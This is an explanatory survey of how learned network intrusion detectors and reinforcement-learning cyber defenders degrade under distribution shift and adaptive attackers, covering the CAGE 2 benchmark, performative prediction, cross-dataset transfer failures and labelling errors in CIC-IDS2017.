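# Distribution shift and adaptive attackers in learned network defence: intrusion detectors and reinforcement-learning defenders

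## Learned detectors, reinforcement-learning defenders and the kinds of change they face

Learned network defence uses machine learning to protect computer networks, and it takes two main forms. A learned detector scores traffic as benign or malicious and raises an alert when the score is high. Someone else, usually an analyst, decides how to respond. A reinforcement-learning defender chooses the response as well. It is a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, and it learns by trial and error when to inspect a machine, remove an intruder from it or rebuild it from a clean copy.

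The traditional alternative is a set of rules that experts write and maintain by hand. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, write that networks and services change so quickly that keeping such rules current has become slow and difficult, which is the usual reason for moving away from them. A learned system can also become outdated, because it reflects one network over one period, or a simulator's version of a network. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. Adaptive attackers cause some of this shift by changing their behaviour in response to the defence.

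### From packets to an alert

Suppose a laptop and a web server exchange a few hundred packets. A sensor on the path groups the packets that share the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol, and exports one short record of the conversation in a format such as NetFlow or IPFIX. This record, called a flow, holds the addresses, the duration, and the number, size and timing of the packets, but none of their content. In *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) say that intrusion detection moved to flows because privacy rules, traffic volume and the spread of encryption make it hard to inspect packets one at a time.

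Software then turns the flow into a list of numbers, its features, written x. The model maps x to a score s(x), and the system raises an alert if s(x) reaches a threshold τ. Operators use scores on past traffic to choose τ as a compromise, because a lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign flows.

A supervised classifier learns from flows labelled benign or malicious and looks for whatever separates the two groups. An anomaly detector learns from benign traffic alone and scores each new flow by how badly it fits the pattern. The anomaly detector is attractive because it needs no examples of attacks, but it treats anything unfamiliar as suspect, and Sommer and Paxson warned in 2010 of the gap between what a detector can measure and what makes behaviour malicious. The two designs therefore tend to make different errors. A new accounting program may repeatedly set off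 the anomaly detector but not the classifier, while the classifier can easily miss a new type of attack that the anomaly detector flags.

Most detectors of either design classify each flow separately. El Mahdaouy and colleagues argue that the evidence of many attacks is spread across several flows. For example, an infected machine may contact its controller every hour through connections that each look ordinary on their own.

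Even a good detector faces a problem of arithmetic. Take a network with 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious flows, and its false-positive rate (the share of benign flows that it wrongly flags) is 1%. It will raise 99 true alerts a day and about 100,000 false ones. An analyst who opens an alert at random has roughly one chance in a thousand of finding an attack. With π for the malicious share of traffic, t for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate,

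P(malicious | alert) = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

and since π is one in 100,000 here, nearly everything depends on f. For half of the alerts to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.001%. El Mahdaouy and colleagues trace this point, the base-rate fallacy, to a paper by Axelsson from 2000, and they hold that the problem persists in current deep-learning detectors.

By the same arithmetic, a small shift can add many false alerts. If the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.6%, the analysts get about 60,000 more a day. If the benign scores follow a bell curve and 1% of them exceed the threshold, an upward drift of less than a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to cause that rise.

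### One step of a reinforcement-learning defender

Unlike a detector's alerts, a defender's actions change the network and what the defender sees next, so its task has to be modelled as a sequence of decisions. At each step the defender receives an observation, such as an alert on a file server, and picks an action, such as restoring that server from a clean image. It then receives a reward, in this case a small penalty because the server was temporarily offline. The network moves to its next state, in which the server is clean but the intruder still controls the laptop used to attack it. The sum of the rewards in one episode is called the return.

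*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning in security, starts from the textbook model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

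Network defenders rarely know the state. An attacker may hold stolen passwords that no sensor has noticed. A partially observable Markov decision process adds a set of possible observations and a function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o once action a has led to state s′. The defender can then keep a belief b, a probability for every possible state, and revise it after each step:

b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

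where η scales the result so that it sums to one. The sum carries the old suspicions forward through the known dynamics; the factor O then favours the states that best explain the new observation. Exact updating is hopeless at any realistic size. Le and Stadler count about 10³⁹ states in a simulated network of 11 hosts, and they approximate the belief with a sample of simulated states.

None of the above lets the attacker choose its actions. Modelling those choices requires a Markov game. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) gives the two-player, partially observable version. The defender and attacker each have their own actions, observations and reward function, and the transition T(s′ | s, d, a) depends on both the defender's action d and the attacker's action a.

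The two models are closely related. If the attacker follows a fixed policy πᴬ, one can average over its actions,

P(s′ | s, d) = Σₐ πᴬ(a | s) · T(s′ | s, d, a)

and the game shrinks back to a decision process with one player. Training against a scripted attacker does exactly this. The attacker becomes part of the dynamics, and the defender learns P as a whole, with no way to separate the network's contribution from the attacker's. When a different attacker turns up, P changes even though every cable and server is where it was. A defender that keeps a belief will then also update it with the wrong dynamics.

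### CAGE 2

Researchers compare most of these defenders on CAGE 2, a simulated network-defence task that began as a public competition in 2022. It runs in a simulator called CybORG. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe it from the organisers' side, at the Australian Defence Science and Technology Group. The network serves a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets:

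- The user subnet has five hosts of no great importance.
- The enterprise subnet has three servers and the machine from which the defender works.
- The operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which the factory cannot do without.

Firewalls separate the subnets, so an attacker has to take over several machines in turn to get from the first subnet to the last, as *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) explains. The attacker starts each episode with full control of one user host, and the defender can never remove it from that host. To take over another host, the attacker must discover it, scan its services, exploit one of them and then raise its privileges to full (root) control. Once it has root control of the operational server, it can disrupt the service with an action called Impact.

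On each turn the defender can do nothing (Sleep), scan the whole network (Monitor) or act on one host. It can Analyse a host, plant one of several decoy services on it, Remove an intruder, or Restore the host to a known good state. Remove fails once the intruder has root control. Restore always works, but it takes the host out of service and, in Le and Stadler's account, also wipes the decoys. Kiely and colleagues count 145 actions, which is consistent with two actions that have no target and eleven that can each target any of the 13 hosts.

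The defender sees a string of bits for each host. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) adds that the normal activity of simulated users on the network causes false alarms. Monitoring also misses some exploits, and Potteiger and colleagues put the chance that it catches one at 95%.

Kiely and colleagues give the reward at each step as

R = −0.1(h − 1) − v − r − 10i

where h is the number of hosts and v the number of servers under the attacker's root control, r is 1 if the defender has just used Restore, and i is 1 if the attacker has just carried out Impact. The "− 1" excuses the defender for the first foothold. Losing an enterprise server thus costs one point every turn, and restoring it costs one point once, so a prompt Restore soon pays for itself. A perfect return is zero and all others are negative.

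Two scripted opponents attack the network. B-line is given the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has no prior information and tries to take every host in a subnet before moving to the next. A third script does nothing, which tests whether the defender can leave a quiet network alone. The competition ran episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps. The returns below indicate the scale.

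| Defender | B-line, 30 steps | Meander, 30 steps | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −218.7 | −39.3 | −1134.0 | −972.4 |
| Only ever uses Restore | −58.3 | −44.3 | −184.3 | −192.6 |
| Organisers' learned baseline | −8.8 | −7.3 | −30.2 | −22.2 |
| Wolk and colleagues, voting ensemble | −3.4 | −6.5 | −11.5 | −19.5 |
| Le and Stadler | −3.4 | −4.2 | −12.8 | −11.6 |

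The three learned defenders all use proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that makes successful actions more likely through updates of limited size. Against B-line, an idle defender loses about 11 points a turn over the long episodes, presumably mostly from the repeated Impact penalty. Meander is slow enough that, over 30 steps, a defender that only restores does slightly worse than one that does nothing. The last two rows are not a fair comparison, because Le and Stadler trained a separate policy for each attacker, while Wolk and colleagues' ensemble was not told which attacker it faced.

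Comparing returns between papers also calls for caution, because a gap of a point or so may mean nothing. *CybORG++* (2024) lists bugs in the original code, including defensive actions that did not work as intended and an inconsistent reward calculation, and some later studies use a corrected re-implementation called MiniCAGE. Descriptions of the task also differ. Le and Stadler's model has 11 hosts, with four clients instead of five and no defender machine. It also penalises the defender for intruders with ordinary user access, whereas Kiely and colleagues mention a penalty only for root control.

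### The kinds of distribution shift

Write x again for the features of a flow and y for its correct label. Training data come from a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. For example, when a company moves its meetings to video, long, heavy flows that used to be rare become common. These flows are as likely to be benign as before, but the detector was trained on few of them, so its scores for them may be little better than guesses.

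In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y), the distribution of features within each class, stays the same. Suppose a worm spreads through the network in the earlier calculation and malicious flows rise from 100 to 10,000 a day, all resembling the old ones. The detection rate and the false-positive rate don't change, because each is measured within a single class, but the share of alerts that are real rises from about 0.1% to 9%. More often the shift goes in the other direction, when a detector trained on data full of attacks is deployed on a network with hardly any.

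Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), the relation between features and label. Suppose some machines upload a few gigabytes to a cloud storage service every night, and for years these uploads have been backups. Then an intruder starts sending stolen files to the same service, at the same hour and in similar amounts. Feature values that used to indicate a backup can now indicate theft. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this case is harder because the observed distribution of the data can stay the same while the detector's decision boundary becomes wrong. Monitoring p(x) requires no labels, but to notice a change in p(y | x), somebody has to find out which uploads were theft.

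Real changes seldom fit just one category. Label shift also changes p(y | x), because Bayes' rule makes p(y | x) proportional to p(x | y)p(y), but an operator who knows the new class proportions can correct for this by rescaling the detector's scores. A new family of attacks changes p(x | malicious), and the harm depends on where its flows fall in feature space. The detector has to extrapolate if they fall in a region that used to be empty, while flows that fall among benign ones cause concept drift.

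The literature uses "concept drift" for nearly all of this. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe it broadly as learning while the target distribution drifts over time. Michel and colleagues first distinguish it from "data drift", in which behaviours persist and only their frequency changes, but then reproduce a formal definition by Hinder and colleagues that counts any difference between the distributions at two points in time. The video meetings are concept drift under that definition. Below, the term means only a change over time in the relation between features and the correct label.

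A reinforcement-learning defender's decision process can change in similar ways, although it has no labels to become outdated. A new firewall rule or an extra server alters the transitions, a different sensor alters the observation function, and a new attacker alters πᴬ. Potteiger and colleagues give the attacker an additional, stealthy exploit that monitoring detects 10% of the time, which makes a lack of alerts much weaker evidence that the network is safe.

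### Change that responds to the defence

The company would have started holding video meetings whatever detector it ran, but the intruder may well have chosen the backup hour because of the detector. Michel and colleagues describe drift in attack detection as permanent and "partly adversarial", because legitimate behaviour keeps changing by itself and attackers alter their tactics in response to security teams tracking them. The two sources of change can look alike in the data, but they call for different remedies. Retraining may catch up with changes in legitimate behaviour, but an attacker who responds to the detector will also respond to the retrained one.

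Perdomo and colleagues supply the mathematics for the second case, under the name performative prediction. Let θ stand for the parameters of the deployed model. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of data. Here there is a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that appear once model θ is in use, and a model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

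PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The problem is difficult because θ appears in both the loss and the data. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises PR. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it induces, so that retraining would return the same model. The two can differ. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. If μ is the original bias and ε is the strength of the feedback, the stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2, a model that ignores the feedback uses 0.2, repeated retraining settles at 0.25, and the optimal parameter is about 0.33.

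Retraining is guaranteed to converge only when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model produces a suitably small change in the data distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge without these conditions.

Suppose a detector in that position flags uploads above a certain size, and an attacker always splits stolen files into pieces just under the limit. Each retraining produces the best detector for the current data. At first this means lowering the limit to catch the latest pieces, and the attacker responds by making them smaller. Eventually the limit is so low that false alarms on ordinary uploads do more harm than the missed thefts would, and the best detector is one that stops flagging uploads. The attacker then goes back to large files, and the cycle begins again.

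Until recently the theory offered little here because almost all earlier work assumed that predictions influence outcomes weakly and smoothly, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026). *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops this assumption and proves that a broad class of learning procedures reaches stability under any distribution map. The class consists of procedures that, over time, do nearly as well as the best single model in hindsight. The stable result does not necessarily have a low loss, and it can be a mixture, meaning a rule for drawing a model at random. For the upload detector, a mixture would mean a limit that varies unpredictably.

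Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that adversarial attacks fit this framework, as do Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. The basic version has no memory, so the same model always induces the same data, regardless of which models were deployed before it. This matters for security because an attacker who spends months learning how a detector behaves breaks that assumption. The survey also covers a version with memory, which is closer to a Markov decision process.

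D(θ) is hard to measure, whichever version is used. It cannot be measured from recorded traffic, because the recorded attackers never faced the detector under test. The scripted attackers in CAGE 2 react when the defender evicts them from a host, but B-line runs the same script against every defender policy.

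## What happens when the network, the period or the mix of attacks changes

Researchers can use recorded traffic to test how a detector performs when conditions change, but not how attackers would respond to it. They train the detector on one recording and test it on another, made on a different network or some years later. Most published scores come from an easier test, in which researchers shuffle the flows of a single recording, train on some and test on the rest. The training and test flows then come from the same machines and software, and often from the same run of an attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that a random forest tested this way catches 100.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of about 1%, but treats this result as a ceiling rather than an estimate of performance in the field.

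### Why a learned boundary is local

A flow record depends on more than what two machines sent each other. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, write it as a function of three things:

flow = F(communication, network, configuration)

"Network" includes bandwidth, open ports and periodic services, and "configuration" means the software that exports the flows and its settings. In one example, a host downloads the same file from the same server on two networks, but the records differ because the service runs on port 22 on one network and port 4022 on the other. In another, one exporter records durations in seconds and the other in milliseconds.

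A detector learns to separate attacks from normal traffic using records from one network, and it can misclassify flows when the network, the period or the mix of attacks changes. Suppose a detector trained in an office has learned that hundreds of tiny, short flows from one machine indicate a scan. In a factory, a temperature sensor that reports every second produces much the same pattern, so the detector raises false alarms all day. The detector can miss attacks for the same reason, for example when a different attack tool spaces out its connections so that they resemble the office's ordinary web traffic.

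The export software can change both the number of flows in a dataset and the performance of models trained on them. An exporter closes a record once a conversation has been quiet for a set time, so a long connection may become one flow or several. Apruzzese and colleagues list two versions of UNSW-NB15, a widely used labelled recording from 2015, with 2.5 million and 1.6 million flows, and two versions of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, another common benchmark, with 3.1 million and 8.3 million. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* re-exported the raw packets of UNSW-NB15 and a second dataset with a different tool, and found that models trained on the new flows consistently outperformed models trained on the old ones.

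### Moving a detector to another network

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, ran a simple version of the test with UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, a recording of traffic from internet-connected devices. The best of their three classifiers was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it correctly classified 95.08% of held-back flows for UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% for TON_IoT. Its accuracy fell to 38.07% when it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, and to 39.54% the other way round.

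Missing features could also have lowered the transferred models' scores. The two datasets share only seven features (duration, protocol, service, and the bytes and packets sent each way), so the transferred models used only those, while the high scores come from the full feature sets. Hossain and colleagues do not report how a seven-feature forest performs on its own dataset, which would have separated the effect of losing features from that of changing networks. Still, losing features should at worst reduce a classifier to guessing, and these forests did worse than guessing. Their published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the first forest caught 38% of the malicious flows and wrongly flagged 62% of the benign ones.

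Accuracy can also overstate how well a model detects attacks. Logistic regression, which scores a flow by a weighted sum of its features, reached 77.79% accuracy on TON_IoT after training on UNSW-NB15. It scored this high because it flagged nearly every flow, and about 78% of the TON_IoT flows are malicious.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, avoided the problem of unequal features by using the same 16 inputs throughout: broad port categories, the protocol and four TCP flags. They trained a decision tree and three neural networks, all small enough for industrial equipment, on a dataset called Edge-IIoTset. They then tested them unchanged on two others, Gotham 2025 and WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alerts that are real) with the detection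 rate t:

F1 = 2Pt / (P + t)

All four models scored about 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset, but only 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL. A rule that flags every flow would score 0.19 on Gotham, where 10.6% of the flows are attacks, and 0.14 on WUSTL, where 7.3% are. None of the models beat that rule on WUSTL.

The table gives detection rates and false-positive rates for some of these transfers. The false-positive rates are calculated from the other published figures.

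| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | 38% | 62% |
| Random forest | TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | 53% | 84% |
| Decision tree | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | 57% | 56% |
| Small recurrent network | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | 61% | 34% |
| Decision tree | Edge-IIoTset | WUSTL | 98% | 99% |
| Small recurrent network | Edge-IIoTset | WUSTL | 67% | 99% |

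The industrial models flagged under 1% of benign flows on Edge-IIoTset itself. Part of the failure on WUSTL may come from the export format, which has no TCP flags, so Hakim and colleagues filled those four inputs with zeros. But the models relied mostly on the port categories. The decision tree's most influential input marks flows without a destination port. Such flows make up 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset but less than 0.5% in either of the other datasets, so the input was a shortcut that worked on only one network.

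Adding some labelled data from the new network helped one model but not another. When Hakim and colleagues added 14,805 labelled Gotham flows to the decision tree's training data, its F1 score rose from 0.17 to 0.64. A small convolutional network fine-tuned on the same number of flows did not improve.

The pattern also appears beyond small models and industrial traffic. *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Cantone, Marrocco and Bria, 2024) tested four classifiers across CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and corrected versions of both. According to Hakim and colleagues' summary, accuracy fell from near perfect within a dataset to chance level across datasets, and Cantone and colleagues attributed the fall to anomalies specific to each dataset.

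Using a common export format does not solve the problem either. In *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Layeghy and Portmann (2022) took four datasets converted to the same 43 NetFlow features and tested seven models on every pairing of a training network with a different test network. F1 scores fell by an average of 56 percentage points for the supervised classifiers and 28 for the anomaly detectors. Layeghy and Portmann conclude that unsupervised methods generalise better, which seems too generous. They tested the anomaly detectors on samples that were half attacks, where flagging everything earns an F1 of 67%. One of the three, a one-class support vector machine, averaged about 67% on its own networks, so it had little ability to detect attacks that it could lose on a new network.

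Layeghy and Portmann also found large asymmetries. An extra-trees classifier (a relative of the random forest) trained on UNSW-NB15 had an F1 score of 94.83% on the BoT-IoT dataset, but only 4.90% when trained on BoT-IoT and tested on UNSW-NB15. They trace such cases to simple rules on one feature that happen to hold on one network but not the other. The mix of traffic probably matters at least as much. Attacks make up 99.6% of BoT-IoT and 4% of UNSW-NB15, so a rule that flags everything would score 99.8% on the first and 7.7% on the second, a gap of about the same size. F1 scores from different networks are therefore hard to compare, even when a detector's false-positive and false-negative rates stay the same.

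### Foreign attacks against familiar benign traffic

Apruzzese and colleagues advise against moving a whole model between networks, because normal traffic varies so much from one to another. Their framework, XeNIDS, takes the benign flows for both training and testing from one network and changes only where the attacks come from. An organisation could use it to test whether its detector would catch attacks that have so far only hit other organisations.

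Apruzzese and colleagues trained a set of random forests for each network, one per type of attack. With the benign traffic of CTU13, a recording that contains only botnet attacks, the forests reached an F1 of 98.1% on the botnets they had trained on. The score fell to 80.0% when the test also covered botnets from two other networks, and it was 38.1% for denial-of-service attacks. Forests trained on a version of TON_IoT without any botnet traffic still scored 82.1% on other networks' botnets. All these scores for unknown attacks are optimistic, however, because each comes from the forest that did best on a labelled sample of the attack, and a defender would have no such sample of an attack that had not been seen before.

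The test is also easier than a move to a new network, because only p(x | malicious) changes while p(x | benign) stays the same. The false-positive rate depends only on benign flows, so adding foreign attacks to the test cannot raise it. The rate stayed below 0.1% on all but one of the networks.

The second reason is that a detector may flag an attack from another network only because its flows reflect that network's bandwidth, ports and export settings, which make them unlike the local benign traffic. When the whole network is new, the benign flows also differ in these ways, and the detector may flag them too, as the false-positive rates in the table suggest.

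Layeghy and Portmann draw the same distinction between their work and XeNIDS, and the two studies' results differ as expected. Both studies trained random forests on UNSW-NB15 and tested them with the same three other recordings. F1 ranged from 52% to 72% across three groups of attacks when the test used UNSW-NB15's own benign traffic, but was between 0% and 8% when it used the other networks' benign traffic. The comparison is rough because the studies used different features and only Apruzzese and colleagues picked the best forest for each attack.

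XeNIDS can also put the foreign attacks into the training data. When Apruzzese and colleagues trained on local benign traffic and only foreign attacks, F1 was at least 98.6% in every group, often higher than for the local attacks. They were suspicious of this result because a detector can score that well by learning to tell two networks apart. To check, they trained forests to recognise one botnet, Rbot, against the benign traffic of each of four networks, and compared which features mattered most. The importance of most features differed between the forests, and Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule out that traces of the network explained some of the success. A convincing test would be to infect machines on the network in question with Rbot and see whether the detector flags the traffic, but only the network's owner could do this.

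### The same network, years later

XeNIDS's guarantee about false alarms assumes that the local benign traffic does not change. In *Toward a Reliable Evaluation of Machine Learning Schemes for Network-Based Intrusion Detection*, Viegas, Santin and Tedeschi (2023) examined ten years of traffic on a link between Japan and the United States. The MAWI project records 15 minutes of this traffic every day. They used more than 30 terabytes of recordings from 2007 to 2016, containing over 28 billion flows, and described each flow with 62 features. They trained a random forest on traffic from January 2007 and left it unchanged for the rest of the ten years.

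The detection rate had dropped by 20% after one month and by half after five months. In May 2015 the forest detected 7% of the malicious flows. Its accuracy on benign flows fell slightly until the end of 2011 and then rose. Viegas and colleagues associate the rise with a scan of the entire IPv4 address space, which began to cross the link in September 2011 and changed the make-up of the traffic.

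The 28 billion flows are too many to label by hand, so the labels come from MAWILab, which combines the outputs of several unsupervised anomaly detectors. A "missed attack" in this study is a flow that those detectors flagged as anomalous and the forest did not. If the kinds of traffic that MAWILab flags changed over the decade, the measured detection rate would fall even without any change in real intrusions. The decline is still strikingly fast, but the figures are better evidence that the traffic changed than of how many intrusions went undetected.

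The other long recording is Kyoto-2006+, collected at Kyoto University from November 2006 to December 2015. Its flows are labelled differently, based more on where they were going than on what they did. The sensors were 348 honeypots, decoy machines that never start a connection themselves, so almost anything that reaches them is unsolicited and counts as malicious. Attacks make up 89.5% of the data.

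In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) turned this recording into a benchmark for anomaly detectors. They trained 11 detectors on flows from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on three sets: flows from the same years held out from training, flows from 2011 to 2013, and flows from 2014 and 2015. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign flow. AUC does not depend on a threshold, and random scoring gives 50%.

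| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 92.7% | 87.0% | 34.5% |
| Local outlier factor | 91.5% | 79.3% | 35.0% |
| Isolation forest | 86.1% | 75.3% | 27.2% |
| COPOD | 85.6% | 54.2% | 50.4% |
| Autoencoder | 81.0% | 44.1% | 20.0% |

In the last two years, ten of the 11 detectors scored below 50%, most of them far below, which means they tended to rate attacks as more normal than normal traffic. COPOD, the best, performed at chance. Dragoi and colleagues found that the benign flows of 2014 and 2015 differed greatly from those of the training years, while the attacks had come to resemble the old benign flows. This is concept drift in the strict sense, because the same feature values now needed a different label. One likely cause is a jump in the share of DNS traffic (look-ups that turn names into addresses) from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

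Month-by-month results show that one detector's performance on benign traffic declined slowly for years, then dropped suddenly shortly before 2014. Extrapolating from the slow decline would not have predicted the drop.

### Missed attacks, false alarms and the fixed threshold

New attacks and new legitimate services tend to cause different errors. Viegas and colleagues tested this on a controlled network, where they could add one kind of novelty at a time. New content on familiar services made little difference to their random forest. When they added services that were absent from the training data, false positives rose to 13%, and when they added new attacks, the forest missed 68%. They also tested a forest on an older dataset from another network, using only attacks that occurred in both datasets, and found more false positives and more missed attacks.

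Errors can also increase when the detector still ranks flows well. Suppose an update to the export software makes every recorded duration slightly longer, and that this raises the score of every flow, benign or malicious, by the same amount δ. The threshold τ stays where it was. With s₀ for the old score of a random benign flow and s₁ for that of a random malicious one, the false-positive rate f and the detection rate t become

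f = P(s₀ + δ ≥ τ) and t = P(s₁ + δ ≥ τ)

while the AUC is P(s₁ + δ > s₀ + δ), from which δ cancels. The ranking is exactly as good as before, but both rates have changed.

The earlier network has 10 million flows a day. Its benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% of them are above the threshold of 2.33. Suppose the malicious scores follow a second bell curve with mean 4 and the same standard deviation.

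| Shift of all scores | AUC | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 95% | 1% | 100,000 |
| Up by 1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 9.2% | about 920,000 |
| Down by 1 | 99.8% | 75% | 0.04% | about 4,400 |

The upward shift is a nuisance, but everyone notices it within hours. The downward shift is more dangerous because the share of attacks that get through rises from 5% to 25% while analysts see far fewer alerts, which they may well mistake for an improvement.

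An operator can correct this kind of drift by collecting recent traffic that is known to be benign and moving the threshold to the score that only 1% of it exceeds. This requires no labelled attacks, and in the example it restores both rates. However, a new threshold can't fix a detector's poor ranking of attacks against benign flows. If attacks tend to score above benign flows throughout the range, the detection rate is higher than the false-positive rate at every threshold, but in four of the six transfers in the first table it was lower. For those detectors, and for most of the Kyoto detectors in 2014 and 2015, moving the threshold would only trade missed attacks for false positives, or the reverse. The ten-year study reports error rates at a single threshold and no AUC, so its results don't show how much of the drop in the forest's detection rate a better threshold could have reversed.

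## Faults in benchmark data that hide the problem

Several of the classifiers that failed on a new network had scored 95% or more on the recording they were trained on. Those first scores were probably too generous, which would explain part of the drop, along with real differences between the networks. Laboratory recordings contain accidental patterns, such as an attacking machine that always runs the same operating system. A detector can use such a pattern to separate attacks from normal traffic without learning what an attack is, which researchers call shortcut learning. A random split can't reveal this because the training and test flows contain the same patterns, so a detector that relies on them still scores near 100%.

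### The making of CIC-IDS2017

The best-documented case is the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*. The institute built it because most of the eleven datasets it had examined, going back to 1998, seemed out of date and unreliable. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) went back through the whole process, from the raw packets to the published scores.

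The institute set up a victim network and a separate attacker network. Software agents trained on real users' behaviour produced the benign web, email and file-transfer traffic. Over five days the researchers ran common attacks against the victims, including password guessing, denial of service, port scans and a botnet. The program CICFlowMeter then turned the packets into 2.8 million flows with about 80 features each, and roughly 20% of the flows are malicious. The labels depend only on addresses and times, so a flow counts as malicious if it ran between an attacker and a victim during the period set aside for that attack.

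### Badly built flows and wrong labels

CICFlowMeter closed a flow at the first FIN packet. In TCP, a FIN means only that one side has finished sending, and the connection ends when both sides have sent one. The last few packets, usually just an ACK and a FIN, therefore became a separate flow with the same label as the connection they came from. Engelen and colleagues found that these leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset and as much as half of some attack classes.

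The labelling rule does not depend on what a flow contains, so failed connections count as attacks. The botnet's controller rejected two out of three connections from infected machines, and the rejected connections carried no meaningful botnet traffic. In the website password-guessing class, only 151 of 1,365 correctly built flows contained any data from the attacker.

Other researchers found further errors. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, by Lanvin and colleagues, describes duplicated or out-of-order packets and attacks that were never correctly labelled. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *CNS2022 Code*, published scripts that relabel both CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. According to its summary on the research portal CPS-VO, their accompanying paper reports undocumented errors in how attacks were staged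 and in the features and labels of both datasets.

CIC-IDS2017 at least has a label for every flow. Garcia and Valeros (2023), in *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets*, examined 36 datasets and found 14 with labels only in the names of files or directories. An infected computer also sends routine broadcasts from its operating system, and if the whole capture counts as malicious, a model may learn to flag those broadcasts.

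Engelen and colleagues corrected CIC-IDS2017 in two steps. They repaired CICFlowMeter and rebuilt the flows, then gave attack flows without a payload the new label "attempted". Judging by the class counts, they relabelled about 9,100 flows. At each stage they trained a random forest on 75% of the flows and tested it on the rest, counting "attempted" flows as benign.

| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, flows rebuilt | F1, also relabelled |
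|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Web cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Web SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average, all classes | – | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The original random forest caught only 45% of the botnet flows, yet the average score was 0.99 throughout. Botnet flows make up 0.07% of the original data, so a detector could miss them all and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Results for the smallest classes are unreliable, since the test set had only three SQL injection flows.

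Other corrections also raised scores. *Network Intrusion Detection*, by Rosay and colleagues, presents a new extraction tool and reports significant improvements for every algorithm tested on the rebuilt flows. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*, which used CIC-IDS2017 as its second dataset, also suggests that such corrections raise scores.

Correcting the data does not ensure that the detectors work, and they are still tested on a random split of one recording. Engelen and colleagues found that the forest had originally recognised botnet flows by their RST packets, which abort a connection, so it had learned to detect failed connections. After the correction, the absence of RST packets became an important sign of a botnet, presumably because the failed connections now counted as benign. This is hardly a better way to define a botnet, even with an F1 of 0.99.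 When Cantone and colleagues tested detectors on datasets other than the ones they were trained on, including corrected versions, accuracy still fell to chance.

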